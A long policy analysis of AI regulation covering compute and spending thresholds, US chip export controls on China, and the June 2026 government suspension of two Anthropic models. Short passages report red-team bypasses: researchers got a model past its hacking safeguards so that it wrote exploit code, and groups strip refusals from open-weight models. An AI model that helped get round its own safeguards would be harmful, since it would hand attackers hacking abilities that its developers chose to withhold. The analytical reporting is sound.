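At least one risky model already falls below the line. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that only a few models had passed 10^26 and that the latest from the Chinese company DeepSeek had not. US government testers had found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack, or to talk out of their safety rules, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Safeguards can therefore be weak in a model of any size, but this does not show that DeepSeek's models were as capable of helping with an attack as the largest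 ones.

Compute is still hard to replace. Developers can test for dangerous abilities only once a model exists, and a company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to test badly. Under SB 53, a good definition should be simple, let developers know early whether it covers them, and allow outsiders to check it. Compute does well on all three. Compute is better suited to choosing which models to examine than to judging how dangerous they are.

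The threshold therefore needs regular updates. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, so it should be able to react faster.

### Regulating by company size or spending

Lawmakers could regulate developers instead of models. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that California require frontier developers to report serious incidents with any of their general models, including internal ones and those still in training. It is not publicly known whether the internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was trained with more than 10^26 operations, but this rule would apply either way. The institute expects models below the threshold to surpass today's best models soon.

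Revenue is the simplest measure of size because companies already calculate it for their accounts, but it is a poor guide to danger. A laboratory funded by investors or a government grant can train a very powerful model while selling almost nothing, and a retailer may earn billions without training any model. SB 53 excludes the retailer by applying its heavier duties only to developers with both a large model and large revenue. However, a rich developer also avoids those duties if its model is efficient enough to fall below the size threshold.

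Spending on AI is closer to what matters than training compute is. The original RAISE bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the 90-day run in the example would cost about $86 million and fall below both thresholds. A run of 10^26 FLOP on the same chips would cost about $139 million. A threshold based on total annual spending on AI research would be harder to avoid, because it would also count failed experiments, purchased data and the large models from which a company distils small ones.

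A fixed spending threshold also drifts, but towards missing stronger models, because $100 million buys more compute as chips get cheaper. Companies that own their chips can choose how to spread the cost over several years. A small team that starts from someone else's open-weight model spends almost nothing on the ability it inherits, so no test based on size would catch that team.

### Effects on concentration of power

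The American laws cost small developers very little. A company below 10^26 FLOP has no obligations, and one above it with less than $500 million in revenue must provide only a short report and incident reports, and does not face SB 53's fines. Anyone who can spend about $139 million on a training run can afford the paperwork. The European threshold is lower, at 10^25 FLOP. A run of that size costs about $14 million at the same assumed price, and there is no revenue test to spare a young company. Even so, the cost of chips is a much bigger barrier to newcomers than the cost of compliance.

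The larger worry is that big developers gain influence over the officials who watch them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices, because companies hold much of the expertise, while government checks their claims. Regulators who learn the subject from a few companies may come to see it as those companies do. The European Commission has also promised "increased trust" to firms that sign its voluntary code of practice. Anthropic supported SB 53 and OpenAI now wants to amend it, so the largest firms clearly have a voice. It is less clear that they use it to hurt smaller rivals, since OpenAI's proposed changes would add to its own duties.

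Disclosure can also limit the power of the largest firms. DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that California's SB 53 requires developers to publish their reports, while the EU has them report to regulators. Publication lets journalists, researchers and competitors do some of the checking. SB 53 also protects employees who warn officials about catastrophic risks.

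California's definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, crimes that AI commits without human oversight, and AI that escapes control. An AI system that follows a chief executive's orders to help seize power fits none of these. The law also exempts lawful activity by the federal government, so it does little about the coups that Forethought describes. Its fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company that barely counts as large, whereas the European maximum rises with revenue once a company passes €500 million.

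### Effects on catastrophic misuse

Thresholds help most with the first model to have a given dangerous ability. If the strongest models are tested before release, their developers may discover that one can help make a biological weapon in time to add safeguards or withhold it. Officials also get a warning. At the threefold rate, developers could reproduce the same ability below the European line a little over two years later, which gives vaccine makers, DNA suppliers and software firms time to prepare. The warning is useful only if someone acts on it, and distillation could make the time to prepare much shorter.

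The quality of the tests matters as much as their coverage. Under SB 53 the company chooses the tests, decides what result counts as dangerous and publishes a summary, which can omit details it considers sensitive. The EU can demand access and test a model itself, but with 36 people it cannot examine many models closely.

Compute thresholds do not directly reduce the danger from models trained with less compute than they specify. A group that trains away a capable open-weight model's refusals uses far less compute than any threshold. As more developers become able to make capable models below the thresholds, there are more possible attackers, and the laws cover a smaller share of the models they use. California's legislators acknowledged this when they wrote that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and might need another law.

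### Effects on great-power racing

A domestic threshold has little effect on a race. No US state makes developers wait for approval, and reporting costs far less than training, so supporters of racing have only weak grounds to call the laws a handicap. China might learn from published test results how close it is to the American frontier, which could encourage the risk-taking in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But companies already advertise what their AI systems can do, so the laws make little new information public.

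Compute could matter more if the two powers ever wanted a verified limit on training, because both sides could count it. Inspectors would need records of what the chips did over time as well as a count of the chips, since a state could do the example run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP with 5,000 chips over 360 days instead of 20,000 over 90. If efficiency rises threefold a year, a cap meant to hold abilities steady would also have to fall by two-thirds each year, and governments that might by then prefer to go faster would have to agree to each cut.

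### Scores

The first row describes a compute threshold that stays fixed until 2030. The second describes a rule that applies the same duties to every general model made by a developer that spends heavily on AI.

| Design | Concentration of power | Catastrophic misuse | Great-power racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute line that triggers disclosure and testing | 0 (low confidence) | +1 (low) | 0 (medium) |
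| Spending line that triggers the same duties for all of a developer's general models | 0 (low) | +1 (medium) | 0 (medium) |

On concentration of power, public reports and protected whistleblowers roughly offset the influence that large firms gain with regulators. A duty to report any attempt to give AI systems secret loyalties, or to use them against constitutional limits, could raise both scores to +1. On misuse, the spending threshold deserves more confidence because a large company's models would stay covered by the law despite efficiency gains and distillation within the company. Neither design changes great-power racing much without an agreement between states.

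The misuse scores would change if independent testers found that a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP matched the strongest models on biology and hacking tests within a year of those models' release. Thresholds would then give too little warning for most defences, and the score for the fixed line would fall to 0. The score for the spending line would also fall if the developer was too small to fall under it.

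## Do chip export controls slow the race or speed it up?

Compute thresholds set duties for companies that train large models, while chip export controls try to limit which countries can train such models at all. The United States has used export controls against China since 2022, on the theory that a country short of advanced chips will fall behind in AI. People who agree on most other AI policy questions disagree about whether the controls make great-power racing safer or more dangerous.

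### How the controls work

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring an export licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Its main measure of a chip's power is total processing performance (TPP), the number of trillions of operations the chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including TSMC's in Taiwan.

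A fixed limit tempts sellers to design products just below it. Nvidia first sold Chinese buyers chips with slower chip-to-chip connections. BIS closed that loophole in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay below the new limits.

US policy then changed direction repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. According to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026), Washington announced a ban on H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed it a few months later. In December it went further and agreed to sales of the H200, which does as many operations a second as the H100 and has more memory. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS considers each H200 sale case by case, exporters must vouch for their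 customers, and shipments to China cannot exceed half of the chip's US sales. The Treasury collects a 25% tariff.

Beijing responded by telling its technology companies to pause their orders, then gave some of them conditional approval while reportedly requiring them to buy Chinese chips as well. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China under these licences, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

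### Overseas data centres and the defence bill

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia chip could rent time on one in another country. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November closed much of this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China or their foreign subsidiaries. The limit counts linked data centres together and also applies to a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips. Operators already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

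The limit equals about 750 H100s, which would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40% of top speed, the rate used in the earlier example of 20,000 chips. Chinese companies could still rent smaller amounts at several unconnected sites, which would help them serve customers with finished models but do little for one large training run.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on. American-owned buyers are exempt. Most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, has now been formally rescinded.

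Congress may soon write stricter limits into law. In July 2026 three bills entered the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, as Senator Jim Banks's office's *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) recorded. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the required lawmakers to agree to them. Faisal describes the terms:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. The ban was two years in an earlier version. Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
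- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after giving their governments 150 days to adopt matching controls.

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law. But a similar proposal, the GAIN AI Act, was dropped from last year's bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

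### Smuggling, rented chips and distillation

Chinese developers have relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips in data centres just outside China, and the outputs of American models, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Export controls have addressed each of these late.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but nobody has a reliable count. Once a chip leaves the first buyer's warehouse, an exporter may know only what is in the paperwork.

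Location checks could make smuggling harder. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key in its hardware and sends it back. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that responds in *t* milliseconds can be at most 150*t* km away. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 13 milliseconds, it is not in the Chinese island province of Hainan, about 2,000 km away, or anywhere farther off. A slow response proves little, because networks cause delays, and a smuggler can disconnect the chip. But a chip that stops responding gives inspectors a reason to visit its registered address.

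Nvidia announced at the end of November that it would require foreign customers who rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips for US audits. But the problem with rented chips is knowing who uses them, and their location doesn't show that. Before Nvidia's announcement, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* pointed out that there was no cap on renting even Blackwell chips, and that cloud companies did not publish how much compute Chinese customers used. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government should require cloud companies to identify their customers, if only to learn how people get around the existing controls.

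Losing the rented chips could hurt Chinese developers badly. Parekh cites a headline in The Information that they face a dire future as the United States tightens access to chips and model outputs. Because cloud companies say little about their Chinese customers, outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the damage would come from losing the chips alone.

Distillation gets around chip controls because the customer buys the output of American chips instead of the chips. If a Chinese company collected ten million answers of 2,000 tokens each from an American model, those 20 billion tokens would cost $300,000 at an assumed price of $15 per million. By comparison, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million at the chip prices assumed earlier. The company would still need many chips to train its own model on ordinary text first, but the answers can spare it much of the work that taught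 the American model to reason or write code.

American companies can close suspicious accounts and hide the step-by-step reasoning that makes the best training material. These are controls on models, and chip export licences don't make them more effective. A company with millions of customers also struggles to tell a distiller from a busy software firm, especially if the distiller spreads its requests over many accounts.

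### How large the gap is

The best evidence on Chinese computing power comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centres from satellite pictures. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips. They counted and measured the cooling units on and around the buildings, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and converted that into electrical power. Moving fans and water vapour showed which buildings were running. They then inferred the likely number and type of chips from estimates of Huawei's sales, allowing four months for delivery.

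Huawei's Horinger data centre has an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each worth about 0.76 of an H100, plus 8,000 older chips. The estimated total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. If the Colossus figure is right, the uncertainty about Horinger means the share could be between about 3% and 12%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

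Comparing single sites can mislead, since a country could spread its chips over many of them, and two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. But Huawei's total sales also suggest a large gap. Huawei sold about 907,000 910C chips up to March 2026, equivalent to roughly 690,000 H100s, which would fill only about 60% of Colossus 2. In September, Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's output of computing power at about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. China is not short of data-centre buildings, however. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of capacity there, compared with 56 in the United States.

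Chips are the bottleneck, in large part because AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a scarce type of fast memory stacked next to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of it as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its own supply, it would match Nvidia's memory but still produce only a ninth as much computing.

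H200 sales could add substantially to China's computing power. Khawam puts the January cap at nearly 900,000 H200s, which would have more computing power than all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029.

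Chinese companies are learning to use Chinese-made chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, written after H20 sales resumed in 2025, found that DeepSeek still ran its models mostly on Western chips, and that trying to train on Huawei's had delayed its next model. Chinese-made chips have begun to run popular models for users, and some developers are starting to train on them, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Answering users is easier than training, because each request needs few chips, while a training run needs thousands working in sync for months. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that is technically plausible.

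The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a 14-fold disadvantage should mean a delay of about 2.4 years. Parekh puts the American lead at three to six months before the November measures and about nine months after them. The difference is probably due in part to smuggling, renting and distillation, to followers learning from published research, and to companies rarely devoting a whole site to one model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would catch up on benchmarks and argued that the more important advantage is total computing power, which determines how much AI a country can deploy.

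### The case that a lead makes room for caution

Supporters of controls argue that a close race is dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger lead lets the leader take more care. Chips are the input the United States can most easily deny China. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, calls China's chip shortage the main obstacle to its overtaking the United States. Alibaba's top AI scientist gave China at most a 20% chance of having the world's leading AI company within five years, mainly because of that shortage.

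Export controls could also lead Washington to hold back by reducing the threat from China. In Katzke and Futerman's example, controls that cut China's chance of building superintelligence from 20% to 5% would be enough to make a self-interested United States wait.

Controls also give the United States something to trade. Beijing wants the chips, or at least the option of buying them, and lobbied hard for access during the Biden administration. Washington could offer to lift restrictions in return for a verified limit on training. Such a limit would be easier to check if inspectors could count and locate the chips. If China already had all the chips it wanted, it would have less reason to accept any limit.

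Chip export controls lead to more caution only if American leaders use the extra time to be careful. If the government treats the lead as a reason to go faster, the controls' drawbacks remain without any added caution. Trump's slogan about winning AI and companies' continued pace suggest this is the more likely course for now, though a new Congress or an accident could change it.

### The case that controls feed the race

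Opponents say Beijing sees the controls as a sign that Washington intends to keep China permanently behind in a technology both consider decisive. A government that believes this has a strong reason to race. Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains when they entered the defence package in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China can also retaliate. SemiAnalysis cites Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's explanation that the United States had to resume Nvidia sales to get China to ship essential industrial materials again.

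Controls may also strengthen the rival they are meant to hold back. David Sacks, the White House official behind the H200 policy, argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, because that gives Washington leverage, than to guarantee customers for Huawei. The argument is that every sale Nvidia loses pays for Chinese research, and that Washington loses its leverage once China can supply itself. The Washington Examiner's *Say no to veto* makes the same argument against the Overwatch Act, warning that giving Congress a veto would speed up Beijing's industrial strategy.

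Trade also gives both countries something to lose. A war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories would hurt China's own AI industry if it relied on their chips, but would hurt mainly the United States if Chinese companies could not buy them. Cutting China off therefore weakens one of Beijing's reasons to keep the peace around Taiwan.

Events since 2025 weaken this argument without refuting it. When Washington allowed H20 and H200 sales, Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chips, citing security concerns about the H20. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association said in January 2026 that China would import chips to catch up and then perhaps take the lead. China had been trying to make its own chips long before October 2022, so ending the controls would probably not end the effort. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the refusals are a negotiating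 tactic. But after the ban on H20s and its quick reversal, any Chinese planner would also conclude that American supply is unreliable, and relaxing the controls now cannot fully undo that.

Huawei has not yet taken the world market that Nvidia's defenders fear losing. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company postponed selling AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home. This suggests that the controls severely limit China's chip supply today. The argument that they help Chinese industry grow mostly concerns the 2030s, when Huawei may have more memory and better manufacturing.

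In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by its hostility to the runner-up. A leader with a lead of 0.4 and a hostility of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.8, which means a 20% chance of disaster. If controls raise the lead to 0.6 and nothing else changes, it takes full precautions. If they also double hostility to 1, its safety level falls to 0.6 and the chance of disaster doubles to 40%. In this model, controls make the race safer only if they increase the lead by a larger factor than they increase hostility. The two sides disagree about which factor is larger, and no one has measured either.

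### What CoCom achieved

The nearest precedent is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States and its allies used from 1949 to 1994 to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. It had no treaty or enforcement staff. Members agreed on lists of goods, any member could veto an exception, and each government policed its own companies.

CoCom's most famous failure was the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, shipped the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state arms maker, supplied the controllers. The export papers described simpler machines that needed no approval. CoCom learned the truth only when an employee of the trading firm involved wrote to it in late 1985, and Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba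 Machine's denial. The scandal became public in 1987, and Congress later banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years. Some American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, although the Soviet navy had begun making its submarines quieter before the machines arrived.

A few milling machines like Toshiba's can serve a shipyard for decades, so one dishonest sale did lasting damage. An AI developer, by contrast, needs tens of thousands of chips and must replace them every few years, so a smuggler who gets a few hundred through achieves little. Chipmaking machines are much more like Toshiba's, since each one prints circuits for years. The MATCH Act's limits on servicing them may therefore matter more than another ban on chips. The Toshiba case also supports location checks, because CoCom relied on paperwork and luck to catch violations.

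CoCom probably helped keep Soviet computing behind, but the Soviet economy was bad at turning inventions into products and would have lagged anyway. Allies lose more trade by joining controls on China than they did under CoCom, because China is a much larger trading partner than the Soviet Union was. ASML, for example, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

CoCom's history is mildly reassuring about racing. The two superpowers signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972 and another abolishing a class of nuclear missiles in 1987, the year of the Toshiba scandal. Western governments also allowed more exceptions to the controls when relations were good. Export controls evidently did not prevent arms control. However, both powers already had enough weapons to destroy each other, and neither was using the controls to protect a lead it thought would be decisive.

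### Effects on concentration of power

Controls give a few US officials power over foreign companies, much of it discretionary. These officials can change which chips China may buy, and what they charge, as part of a trade negotiation. BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote its November rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

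The Overwatch Act would add a weak outside check. It copies the law on arms sales, under which members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to block a sale. None has ever stopped one, because a president can veto them. The notice period still matters because, as Khawam explains, committees usually raise objections in private before the formal notice, and the State Department generally holds a sale back until it has dealt with them.

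A few American firms gain too. American-owned companies are exempt from the new licence requirement in the five added countries, and the version of the Overwatch Act that a House committee passed in January would exempt approved American cloud providers from some licence requirements elsewhere. A Malaysian company that wants to compete with Amazon needs Washington's permission to buy chips that Amazon can buy without it. Nvidia loses Chinese sales and helps with enforcement through tracking software in other companies' data centres.

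Allies depend on these decisions but have no vote on them. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would have to follow American rules on machines they sold years ago. Their governments would have 150 days to agree, which seems more like a deadline than a negotiation.

Chip scarcity may also concentrate power inside China. Beijing has been pooling computing power in a national network since 2022, and CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* notes that one official, Ding Xuexiang, leads both the top science commission and the group that steers chip funding. The controls cannot explain all of this, but a government that rations scarce chips decides which companies survive. But fewer chips also leave the Chinese state less computing power for surveillance and its military.

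### Effects on catastrophic misuse

If the controls leave fewer developers able to train a frontier model, criminals have fewer sources from which to steal or download one. A delay also helps defenders. If the controls held up a Chinese developer's next major model by six months, for example, software companies would have six more months to fix flaws the model could find.

But the developers who remain learn to use chips more efficiently, and many of them publish their weights. Hugging Face links limited computing power to the spread of efficient open-weight models. A model that needs fewer chips to train also tends to need fewer to run, so more people can use it on their own machines. Chip controls do nothing about a model once its weights are public. A terrorist group or criminal gang needs far fewer chips than the 750-chip limit, so the controls affect misuse only through the companies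 that train the models.

### Scores

The first row covers the controls in force in December 2026 and the three bills. The second adds a standing offer to sell China advanced chips in return for a verified limit on training.

| Design | Concentration of power | Catastrophic misuse | Great-power racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls with tracking and congressional review | −1 (medium confidence) | 0 (low) | −1 to +1 (low) |
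| The same controls, with chips offered for verified limits | −1 (low) | 0 (low) | 0 to +1 (low) |

The range for racing is wide because there is good evidence of a real gap in chips but little good evidence about what either government will do with it. If Washington offered China chips in exchange for limits on training, it would be using its lead for something other than going faster, and it would soften the message that China must stay behind. Such a trade is possible, since Washington has already traded chips for industrial materials, but neither government has proposed it, and China might take the chips and break the limits.

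The racing scores would change most if, before the end of 2027, a Chinese model trained entirely on Chinese chips came within six months of the best American one. The controls would then no longer be giving the US much of a lead but would still be provoking Beijing, so the first design would score −1 and the second 0.

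## What happens when a government decides who may use a model?

Chip controls limit who can train a powerful model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which runs those controls, also limited who could use a finished one. Its order covered two models from Anthropic and stayed in force for 18 days. The White House has since set up a process for checking models before release, but as of October it had not published the rules. Senators have been drafting a law that would let the government block a model outright.

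### Eighteen days in June

In April, Anthropic warned that Mythos, then its newest model, was unusually good at hacking. On 9 June it released a newer model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, has strong safeguards against hacking requests. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for using such models to defend software.

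On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government letter that barred all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban applied both inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

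The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners. The researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic called this routine defensive work. It reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code.

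On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help test them, a share of its computing power, and quick warnings about serious bypasses.

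### Costs, gains and review

Ordinary customers lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks, and Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two. Many partners, including foreign ones, were still waiting when the order ended. The order was meant to hold back hackers, but it also took a leading tool for finding flaws away from people who repair them. The German broadcaster DW expected the block to set back Anthropic's plan to go public, though the company filed for its share sale in October.

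The security gain from restricting a model depends on how much risk it adds beyond the models that remain available. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same work with a model still on sale, so removing it hardly changed how many people could misuse that ability. The new filter likewise blocked only one way to get an ability that was still available elsewhere.

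Officials had a better case on 12 June than these results suggest. They knew a bypass existed and might not have known how far it went. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Such a jailbreak in Fable 5 could have given the public the hacking skill Anthropic reserved for Mythos 5 users. A few days' pause to rule this out would have been reasonable. But a ban on foreigners would not stop American criminals, and it forced a total shutdown only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

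Commerce published neither the order nor its evidence, so the public knows about the case mainly from the company that lost access to its own market. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) infers that the legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets Commerce tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never one this broad. The act also exempts most decisions under it from the usual court review of agency action. In practice, the officials who issued the order also reviewed it, in talks with a company that could not sell its best product until they were satisfied.

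The secrecy also makes it hard to rule out that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. In February the Department of War had declared the company a supply-chain risk, after failed negotiations over military use of its models. Just Security notes speculation that the government singled Anthropic out. Nothing published proves this, but the government could have settled the question with a written explanation that applied the same test to other companies' models.

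### The executive order and the unpublished framework

Ten days before the ban, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409. The official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with three parts:

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
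- Developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
- Developers and the government together choose the partners who get early access, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, not at public release as some news reports describe, so the public may wait longer. The order also cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence. Its closing clause, standard in executive orders, provides that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that the process treats unfairly cannot sue under it.

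The White House finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline and showed it to selected companies. It classified the tests but not the framework, which it still chose not to publish. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," an official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

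Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either. It excludes open-weight models. During the review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log their access. Reviewers would come from several offices instead of a single agency.

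These rules favour the companies that have seen them. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, because smaller and open-source developers had mostly missed the preview. Many of those developers will avoid review because their models are weaker. But a growing company cannot plan for a threshold it has not seen, and it cannot easily argue for a place among the trusted partners without knowing how officials choose them.

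It is also unclear whether the process is voluntary. On 26 June, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested the limited launch. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the ban on Anthropic's models implicitly threatens every other developer. Another Just Security article predicted that courts would quickly stop any mandatory permit system that lacked a basis in statute. Both may be right, since a company that fears an export order has good reason to comply instead of suing.

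### When the company does the choosing

Anthropic was already restricting Mythos before the government stepped in. Under Project Glasswing, it gives selected organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, access to search for flaws before attackers find them. Attackers are known to have used only one of the published flaws that VulnCheck traced to the programme. That record doesn't measure how many attacks the restriction prevented, but the programme shows that a company can use a dangerous ability for defence without offering it to everyone.

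A company's decision about who may use its model is easier to get around than a government's. A bank that Anthropic turns away can try OpenAI, which has strong models and its own reasons to sell them. If Washington required every leading developer to use one approved list, a bank left off it could not get a leading model from any American developer. But nobody elected Anthropic, rejected applicants cannot appeal to a court, and the company keeps the model for itself whatever it decides about others. Anthropic also now keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to detect misuse, which gives one company a detailed record of what many people ask.

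A rule that keeps a dangerous ability from attackers also gives someone exclusive use of it. Under the executive order, the head of the NSA decides which hacking models are too dangerous for immediate release, and the NSA could use those models itself, since it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting the government's own. The agency already had some access to Mythos 5. Nextgov's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access* (2026) refers to the supply-chain dispute, not the June ban. The order provides for limits on how officials may use a model under review, but outsiders cannot check those limits.

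So far the government's periods of exclusive access have been short. A 30-day review followed by a 12-day partner launch like GPT-5.6's would put officials six weeks ahead of the public. On its own, a six-week lead is neither wide nor lasting enough for the coup scenarios described earlier, but repeated periods of exclusive access could create a lasting lead. If each new model stayed with approved users for two months and developers produced a new one every two months, those users would always be a full generation ahead. Anthropic's own limits on Mythos-class models have already lasted longer than any government delay.

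Exclusive access can also matter before it becomes a military advantage. The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical abuses. In one, officials name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner shortly before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. In the other, a president delays a company's model to help a rival in which his family has invested. Under the present arrangement, officials could do either in secret.

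### Should Congress write the power into law?

Supporters of a legal power to block models argue that the state will step in anyway. The Trump administration had campaigned against AI rules and dropped Biden's worldwide licensing plan as too burdensome, but it then imposed the most sweeping restriction on an AI model any US government had attempted. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under Biden, blamed a lack of preparation, saying in remarks PYMNTS took from Politico that officials had dismissed the risks, hired no experts and ended up with an "almost vibes-based system". If a government hostile to regulation will act this way when alarmed, a prepared process with limits looks safer than an improvised one. Anthropic, the target of the June order, agrees that officials should be able to block unsafe models if the process is transparent, fair and set out in statute.

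*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating such a statute in the Senate in September. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had published no text and still disagreed over who should run the safety tests.

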